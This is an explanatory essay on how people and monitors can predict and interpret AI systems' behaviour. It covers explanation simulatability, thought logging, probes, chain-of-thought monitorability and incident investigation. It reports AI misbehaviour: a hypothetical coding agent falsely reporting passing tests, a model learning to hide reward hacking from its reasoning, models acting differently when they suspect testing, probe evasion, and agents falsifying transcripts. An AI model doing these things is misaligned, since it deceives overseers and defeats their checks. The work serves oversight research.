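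He and colleagues also show mathematically that making a model's choices more like people's can leave some users worse off, because they respond by delegating too much. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may make choices closer to what people expect. Even then, people will probably keep projecting their own preferences onto models. If cautious and adventurous people both expect the same model to share their tastes, at least one group is wrong. An agent that learned each user's preferences could reduce the problem, though it would still miss preferences it had no information about.

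There is less evidence about agents that carry out long tasks. He and colleagues tested single choices, and the SWE-WhatIf test of coding agents covered predictions of which agent would do best, not of what an agent would do next.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

A language model can also explain its answers, and a good explanation should help people predict its other answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A user would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has given the user a false mental model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

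Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone who has read a model's explanation of one answer can predict its answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measured it by precision, the share of related questions on which people's predictions match the model's answers, and generality, the variety of questions whose answers the explanation lets people predict. In the study, how plausible an explanation seemed did not correlate with how well it supported prediction. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make them more predictable.

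An explanation can be useful even when the behavior it describes is poor. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes predictability as a training goal, gives the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That is a bad policy, but a user who knows about it can predict that the model will refuse a question about bomb disposal.

Precision alone doesn't show whether the explanation helped, because people might have predicted the answer without it. Newer studies therefore compare predictions with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

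normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The explanation has corrected 30% of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer about a similar case, such as a patient who differed in one or two details. The explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models, by 11% to 37%.

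When the researchers replaced the model's explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer, this gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% in the GPT-5 family. The drop was consistent, so a model's explanations do seem to contain some information specific to that model, but most of the benefit comes from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

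Hong and Roth (2026) found something similar in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which tested three small models that answered questions about a passage. A language model acting as judge predicted their answers to further questions about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4. But one model's reasoning also raised the judge's accuracy in predicting the other models by about 18 points, compared with 24 for the model that wrote it.

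Some of that help may have come from the reasoning giving away the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model's reasoning included a statement that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question was when that office was founded. The judge could infer from the reasoning that the model would decline to answer. Even when written reasoning helps a judge predict a model's answers, that doesn't establish that the reasoning reflects the model's internal processing.

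### People gain less than other models do

Both of those studies used language models to make the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 people the same kind of task. They saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. No group reconsidered the questions without an explanation, so part of this increase could have come from considering each question a second time. Even so, people became far more confident without becoming much more accurate, as the hospital staff did with features of their robot that the tutorial had not covered.

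In the same study, explanations helped language-model judges much more than they helped people. A weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. The comparison isn't exact, because the judges worked with explanations from three models and apparently could decline to guess. But a language-model judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Results from such judges, including the encouraging ones from Mayne and colleagues, are therefore poor evidence of how much an explanation will help a person.

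People's comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but that convincing details could distract people. For example, after reading that a US program provides free or cheap school lunches, one person could work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Another person read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, assumed that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

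Predictions of yes-or-no answers are also easier to score than those of most other language model outputs. Given a model's explanation that a summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article about the Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording. Researchers then have to decide which features of the text a prediction must get right to count as correct.

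### Showing how a chatbot searched

An interface can show facts about how a system produced an answer instead of asking the model to explain itself. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 people who regularly used chatbots to look things up. Each person did four search tasks with four versions of a chatbot that searched the web. The plainest version gave only an answer. Each of the others built on the last, adding first a list of sources, then the search query the system had written from the user's question, and finally a yes-or-no label for whether the sources contained the answer.

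Most participants' mental models were too abstract to explain a particular result. Some thought of the chatbot's information both as a mass of unorganized text and as a structured database. The added details lowered satisfaction, and they made the system easier to interpret only for people who already had a fairly complete mental model. A rewritten query, for instance, means little to someone who doesn't know that the chatbot writes its own queries. Many participants dealt with their doubts by using ordinary web search alongside the chatbot.

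The study suggests that such details need some accompanying instruction. But it was small, and most participants were highly educated people from the researchers' own networks. It relied on interviews, thinking aloud and self-ratings, so it doesn't show whether the extra information helped anyone predict when the chatbot would be wrong.

### Tests on unusual inputs

Researchers have tested very little of this on unusual inputs. The closest evidence from people comes from the GPT-4 study, in which some follow-up questions changed an assumption behind the original question. For example, a question about whether the king of France visited Berlin might be followed by one about the president of a France with no king.

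| Change in the follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Some", "most" or "all" replaced by another | 82% | 84% |
| Context added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption changed | 36% | 40% |

When the follow-up question changed an assumption, people did worse than guessing, even after reading the explanation. One participant noted that GPT-4's explanation applied "if all conditions align", whereas the follow-up had changed a condition. Each figure comes from only 100 predictions, so the differences between columns are uncertain, but the drop in the last row is large. However, the questions were odd hypotheticals rather than cases of faults or bad data.

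Mayne and colleagues deliberately chose realistic cases from existing data, yet 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. It is hard to tell from an average gain of 30% how often explanations will mislead in this way with unfamiliar inputs, and the researchers warn that their measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also did not test models that had a reason to hide how they make decisions.

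For an agent, an unusual input might be a web page containing hidden instructions, a missing file or a tool that returns the wrong data. Researchers could show people an agent's explanations from ordinary sessions and ask them to predict what it would do in these situations. The predictions would need to come from people, since the same explanations may be much more useful to language models.

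## Language models: reading beliefs and goals from text and internal activity

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that logs users out too early. The agent changes the code and runs the project's 50 tests. One of them, which checks when a login expires, fails. The agent then reports that the bug is fixed and all the tests pass.

Like the robot stopped at the doorway, the agent could have done this for several reasons, which call for different responses.

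| Possible cause | What the programmer should do |
|---|---|
| The agent missed the failure in a long printout and took all the tests to have passed | Make the test results shorter and clearer |
| It judged that the failure had nothing to do with its fix, perhaps because the test server is slow | Tell it to report every failure, even ones it considers irrelevant |
| It judged that its fix was broken and was trying to get the work accepted anyway | Stop relying on its reports and recheck its earlier work |

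### Numbers, words and beliefs

The programmer can describe the episode at three levels. The lowest consists of the agent's tool calls, which are its commands to other programs, and its activations, which are the numbers the language model computes internally as it processes text. The middle level is the reasoning that many agents write out before they act. The highest consists of the beliefs and goals that the programmer attributes to the agent.

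| Description | What it might contain | What the programmer can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and activations | One file edited, 50 tests run, 49 passed; thousands of numbers for each word | The test will probably fail again if someone reruns it |
| Written reasoning | "The expiry test timed out. Unrelated to my change." | The agent will probably dismiss other timeouts, if this is how it decided |
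| Belief and goal | It takes the failure to be irrelevant and aims to finish the task | It will leave out any problem it considers irrelevant, but report one it thinks it caused |

The tool calls alone show that the report is false. A programmer who only needs to decide whether to release this version needs no further evidence. The activations, together with the rest of the model, determine what the agent is likely to write next, but nobody can work that out by looking at the activation values.

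Beliefs and goals are the most useful for predicting how the agent will behave on other tasks, such as handling a security warning. They are also the easiest to get wrong, and a mistake will mislead the programmer about all those tasks.

### Propositional interpretability and thought logging

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should try to describe AI systems at this highest level. Propositional interpretability means explaining a system's mechanisms and behavior in terms of attitudes to propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. Belief and desire are two different attitudes, since someone can believe that it is raining without wanting it to rain. Others include supposing something for the sake of argument and credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

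Much research on the inside of language models looks for concepts rather than beliefs or goals. Suppose researchers find that the concepts "report" and "failed test" are active in the coding agent. The agent could be representing "report the failed test" or "don't report the failed test". Even if researchers knew that the agent was representing "the programmer accepts the fix", they couldn't tell from that alone whether this was its goal, its forecast, or something it was supposing while it planned.

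Chalmers separates attitudes that are active now from standing ones. A neural network would encode active attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. For example, a model's judgment that a particular test timed out would be active. A general tendency to treat timeouts as harmless could be a standing belief, which might not show up until a test times out.

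Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind, so that people can discuss an AI system's beliefs without assuming it has one. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. A robot has a "mental state" in the same sense.

The project has a precedent in philosophy. In 1974, David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and working out from those facts what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Donald Davidson had set a similar problem a year earlier, but allowed only facts about behavior. Nobody could carry out Lewis's version on a person, because we don't have that much information about any brain. Researchers with full access to an AI system can record nearly everything it computes, so Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for AI.

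Chalmers's concrete proposal is "thought logging", a second system that takes in the facts about an AI system's computations, and perhaps about its surroundings, and lists its attitudes over time. The paper's example is a short log of a chess program's goal of winning, its 0.8 credence that a certain queen move will win, and its decision to make that move. For the coding agent, a log might contain these entries:

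- Judgment (credence 0.95): the login-expiry test failed.
- Judgment (credence 0.8): the slow server caused the failure.
- Goal: finish the task.
- Action: report that all the tests pass.

This log points to the second cause in the first table. If the agent had missed the failure, the log would contain a judgment that every test had passed. If it had been trying to get bad work accepted, the log would contain a judgment that the fix was broken and a goal of having the programmer accept it.

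A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes one claim arguably also believes endless trivial consequences, such as "the test failed or the moon is green". The log could cover only active judgments, or only attitudes that match a search. Chalmers also wants logs to show which attitudes led to which others. In the example, the programmer could then see whether the agent left out the failure because of the slow server. There is no broad and reliable method of thought logging yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

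### What tools can read from activations

Chalmers assesses existing methods partly by asking what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Most theories rely on information, use or both. A state carries information about a failed test if it tends to occur when a test has failed. The state's use is what it causes the system to do, such as writing "one failure" in a report.

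A probe looks for information. It is a small program, usually a simple classifier, that researchers train to detect one thing from a model's activations. If the activations are a₁, a₂ and so on, a typical probe computes

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

and answers "test failed" if the score is above zero. To find the weights *w* and the constant *b*, researchers give it many examples in which they already know whether a test failed.

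In a 2023 experiment that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and others trained a network on the board game Othello and then trained probes to read the position from its activations. The probes could detect, for example, whether a black tile was on a given square. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe would read the tile as white, and the network's moves became more suitable for a board with a white tile there. This is much better evidence that the network had a model of the board than the probe results alone, because it shows that the network used the information.

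A probe that detected "test failed" in the coding agent's activations would be evidence against the first cause, but might not rule it out. The printout contains the word "failed", so the activations could encode the word even if the agent never used that information. The probe also couldn't distinguish the second cause from the third, since the agent recognizes the failure in both.

Chalmers identifies two further limits. First, each ordinary probe covers only a proposition that somebody thought of in advance, and training it requires knowing the right answers, which is easy for a board game but hard for most real situations. Second, probes detect something like belief, and it is unclear how to train one for goals without already knowing what the goals are. Feng and others (2024) partly overcome the first limit by training separate probes for names and countries, and another that finds which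 name belongs with which country. Together, these probes can read out combinations such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a probe for each one.

Causal tracing tests which internal activations a model uses to produce an answer. In a 2022 study by Meng and others, a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model got it wrong, then restored the originals a few at a time to find which ones brought "Paris" back. They then edited the part of the network they had found, and the model's output placed the tower in Rome and included advice to fly there to see it. But the edited model's output did not mention the Eiffel Tower when the prompt asked about a tower in Rome, so the edit probably did not create a full belief that the tower is there.

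Researchers can use sparse autoencoders without choosing in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to convert a list of activations into a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and to reconstruct the original from it. Researchers hope each entry in the longer list will stand for one recognizable thing. Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The largest autoencoder had 34 million entries, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the entries seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge constantly.

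Chalmers considers the method more suitable for logging than probes because it can find things nobody was looking for. But it mostly finds concepts, and there is no established way to tell how they combine into propositions or which attitude goes with each proposition. Some entries may not be concepts. One was active when Claude was being sycophantic, but a system can flatter people without representing the idea of flattery.

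In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, questions whether the extra network is needed. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this mixing mostly to ordinary flaws in older networks and weak tools for studying them. After standard improvements to one image model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the explanation a working hypothesis, and the evidence from the largest models is still preliminary. Even if it is right, a programmer who knew that a neuron stood for "failed test" still wouldn't know whether the agent planned to mention the failure.

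Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from a model's middle layers by estimating how small changes there affect what comes later. The original version averages these estimates, some of them very noisy, over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, make a separate estimate for each group, and mostly discard the groups that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, this revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. The method could plausibly show "timeout" and "ignore" as the coding agent wrote its report. Those words would be a useful hint, but they would not amount to a belief.

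### Can the same evidence support different beliefs?

If an agent falsely reports that its tests passed, it may believe they passed and want to be accurate, or it may know that one failed and want its work accepted. An interpreter can reconcile almost any action with almost any goal by changing the beliefs attributed to the agent, so critics can reasonably doubt that there is a fact about its beliefs and goals for a thought log to record. Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on use often allow more than one interpretation.

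One way to choose between the interpretations is to find a situation where they lead to different predictions. For example, the programmer could rerun the task with the failure at the top of the printout. An agent that had missed the failure should now mention it, while one that was trying to get its work accepted probably wouldn't. Researchers with access to the activations can also change a suspected belief directly and check whether the agent behaves differently.

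*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a test Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never took the wrong action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80 of them it said it suspected a test, so it may have behaved well only because it thought someone was testing it. The researchers found patterns in the activations that seemed to reflect this suspicion, partly by comparing how the model processed sentences about real and fictional scenarios. When they suppressed the patterns, the model voiced suspicion less often, and with some of them suppressed, it took the wrong action up to 8% or 9% of the time. Suppressing random patterns had neither effect.

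The experiment showed that suspicion affected the model's behavior, but not fully why. A model might behave well during a test because it is hiding bad goals, or because recognizing a test reminds it of its principles. Anthropic thought the second explanation accounted for most of the effect. Even with its suspicion suppressed, the model did no worse than its predecessor, which had taken the wrong action about 11% of the time.

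An operator needs to choose between two interpretations only if they predict different behavior in some situation the agent will meet, but nobody can test every situation to find out whether they do. The MD-88 pilot's likely model of altitude capture gave the right prediction on ordinary climbs and failed only when the captain turned a wheel at the wrong moment. Two accounts of a coding agent could also make the same predictions for thousands of routine tasks but differ on the most important one.

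A separate objection is that internal activity can't reveal beliefs and goals without evidence about behavior. Activity that represents "the programmer accepts the fix" counts as a goal only if it steers the agent toward getting the fix accepted, and a snapshot of the activations doesn't show that. Identifying what a belief is about may also require evidence about the agent's surroundings. If the project has two copies of the login-expiry test, and one passes while the other fails, someone looking only at the agent's activations may be unable to tell which copy its judgment is about.

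This is a good reason not to infer goals from activations alone, but Chalmers's proposal doesn't require doing so. It starts from facts that include the system's inputs, outputs, history and relevant surroundings. Where the surroundings are unknown, a log could use a description that doesn't depend on them, such as "the test file I just ran". Chalmers also relies on the principle that a system has a goal, roughly, when it acts in ways that would achieve the goal if its beliefs were true.

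Describing an agent's beliefs and goals is useful even if a full account of its computation would predict everything it does. Chalmers accepts that such an account may often predict better. But people couldn't follow it, and it would miss patterns that hold across many different computations. For example, a programmer who learns that the agent leaves out failures it considers irrelevant can use that fact on projects with completely different code.

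### How far written reasoning can be trusted

A model's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is much easier to interpret than its activations because it is already in ordinary language. It can include probabilities and goals as well as claims. Chalmers says that, at best, it could work as a kind of thought log.

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Turpin and others in which models often gave false accounts of why they had answered as they did. Even accurate reasoning will usually be incomplete. And if a system doesn't use written reasoning to reach its answers, asking it to produce some won't show how it reached them.

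Reasoning that isn't fully faithful can still help catch problems. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If the coding agent blames the server in its reasoning for a failure it ignored for some other reason, its explanation is false but still mentions the failure, so a person or program reading it would know to check. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe monitoring a model's reasoning as promising but imperfect, and warn that developers' decisions could easily damage it.

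An accident during training at Google shows one way this can happen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good grade without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its reward hacking there. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

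| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. As a rough illustration, suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the second row. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end, but used far fewer suspicious words.

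In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline, although the affected run and the model were both small, and Google didn't use either in a product. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. For the coding agent's supervisor, reasoning that doesn't mention a failure is therefore weak evidence that nothing failed, especially if training has discouraged such mentions.

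Other changes can have a similar effect without anyone penalizing the reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, since a model that can do more internally depends less on writing. The second is how well it can control what its reasoning says. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase control over the reasoning, as could training on text written by other models.

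OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The researchers say both measures are indirect, because a model that can hide its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so. But recent models fit the prediction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

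A company can also miss the problem because it has no test for it. Cheng points out that when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, nobody knew it was unusually good at controlling its reasoning, because the benchmark that measures this did not yet exist.

### Translating activations into text

If models write down less of their reasoning, people will need other ways to find out what they are doing. One recent method translates activations directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build the translator from two copies of the language model under study. It works as follows:

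1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *a* and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies for making the result as close as possible to *a*.

In symbols, training reduces

error = distance between *a* and R(V(*a*))

where V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. The idea resembles a sparse autoencoder, but the information has to pass through ordinary language instead of a long list of mostly zeros.

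Suppose a researcher takes the activation at the point where the coding agent begins to write "all tests pass". The description might read "summarizing finished work; one test timed out but this seems unimportant". That would be evidence for the second cause in the first table, even if the agent's written reasoning never mentioned the timeout.

This method is closer to Chalmers's thought log than probes or sparse autoencoders are. Its descriptions are open-ended, so nobody has to list the possible beliefs in advance, and they can express whole propositions and attitudes. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

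The main difficulty is checking whether a description is true. Training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not whether descriptions are understandable or faithful. In principle, the two copies could come to use a phrase as a code for something else, which would let the reconstructor succeed while misleading a human reader. A false detail could also survive if it barely changed the reconstructed numbers.

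Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use other checks. Across three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training and could reveal facts about a user that the model might infer from context, such as occupation. The researchers compared their findings about Opus 4.6 with those from other interpretability methods, and changed the model's prompts to see whether its behavior matched the descriptions. They also gave the tool to AI agents asked to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

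The last test is the most relevant to practical use because it measures whether the descriptions lead to the right diagnosis. But it doesn't show how often a single description is wrong. A tool that helps across a whole investigation might still mislead the programmer, who has only one false report to explain.

Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could help within 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved more practical, and Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems based on tools that do this. But the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

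Monitors need to be especially reliable when serious problems are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of false success reports and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 50 of every 10,000 reports are false, it will catch 45 but also flag about 100 honest reports. Fewer than a third of its alarms will be correct, and a programmer who checks several false alarms in a row may start to ignore them.

A monitor could also work well in ordinary cases but fail against a model that has learned to evade it. Henry cites research in which Bailey and others made a probe miss every case it should have caught, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A signal's meaning can also change with the task. In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to represent one simple concept, but the pattern did not hold on a different set of texts.

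As the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues in an essay that Henry quotes, even a monitor that misses many problems is valuable if it catches some that other methods miss. For example, a tool that reads activations could catch a shortcut that the model's written reasoning leaves out. The tool adds less if it fails in the same cases as monitoring the written reasoning.

### Inferring motives after an incident

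After something has gone wrong, people often want to know what an AI system was trying to do, because the answer affects what they should fix. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the independent evaluator METR reports on a security incident in July involving OpenAI's agents. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored, not stealing the answers. Both motives could lead to some of the same actions, so a list of the actions would not have been enough to identify the main one.

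According to Henry, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning, along with messages between agents. Such records can support a conclusion about motives if the same purpose appears in many transcripts, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one ambiguous sentence, and if that purpose explains actions that the alternative wouldn't.

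But all this evidence was text that the agents had produced. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale, and could not rule out having missed more skillful falsifications. The investigators also could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore could not change one fact about the situation and see whether the model still acted the same way, which is how the programmer could separate the possible causes of the false test report.

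Henry also notes that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability, so there is no sign that anyone compared the written reasoning with the model's internal activity. METR wrote that this "seemed" to be the main motive, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. The transcripts are good evidence of the purposes the agents wrote about but weaker evidence that no other purpose was involved.

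Reading activations might have helped, but Henry acknowledges that the tools for this are at an early stage. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models carrying out long tasks in complex settings. Storing everything a large model computes also isn't feasible, so Henry suggests recording the output of probes for specific concepts instead. If a company won't give outsiders access to its model, they could run a smaller open model on the same inputs and examine that one, though the two models may process the inputs differently.

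Companies can make later investigations easier by keeping the model, the agent's exact inputs, and protected records of its tool calls available. Investigators could then replay the moment before the unexpected action, vary what the agent knew, and compare its activations across versions. For the coding agent, they might leave the code and the failed test unchanged but tell it that the server was working normally. If it still reported that every test had passed, the slow server would be a poor explanation for the false report, regardless of what the agent had written in its reasoning.
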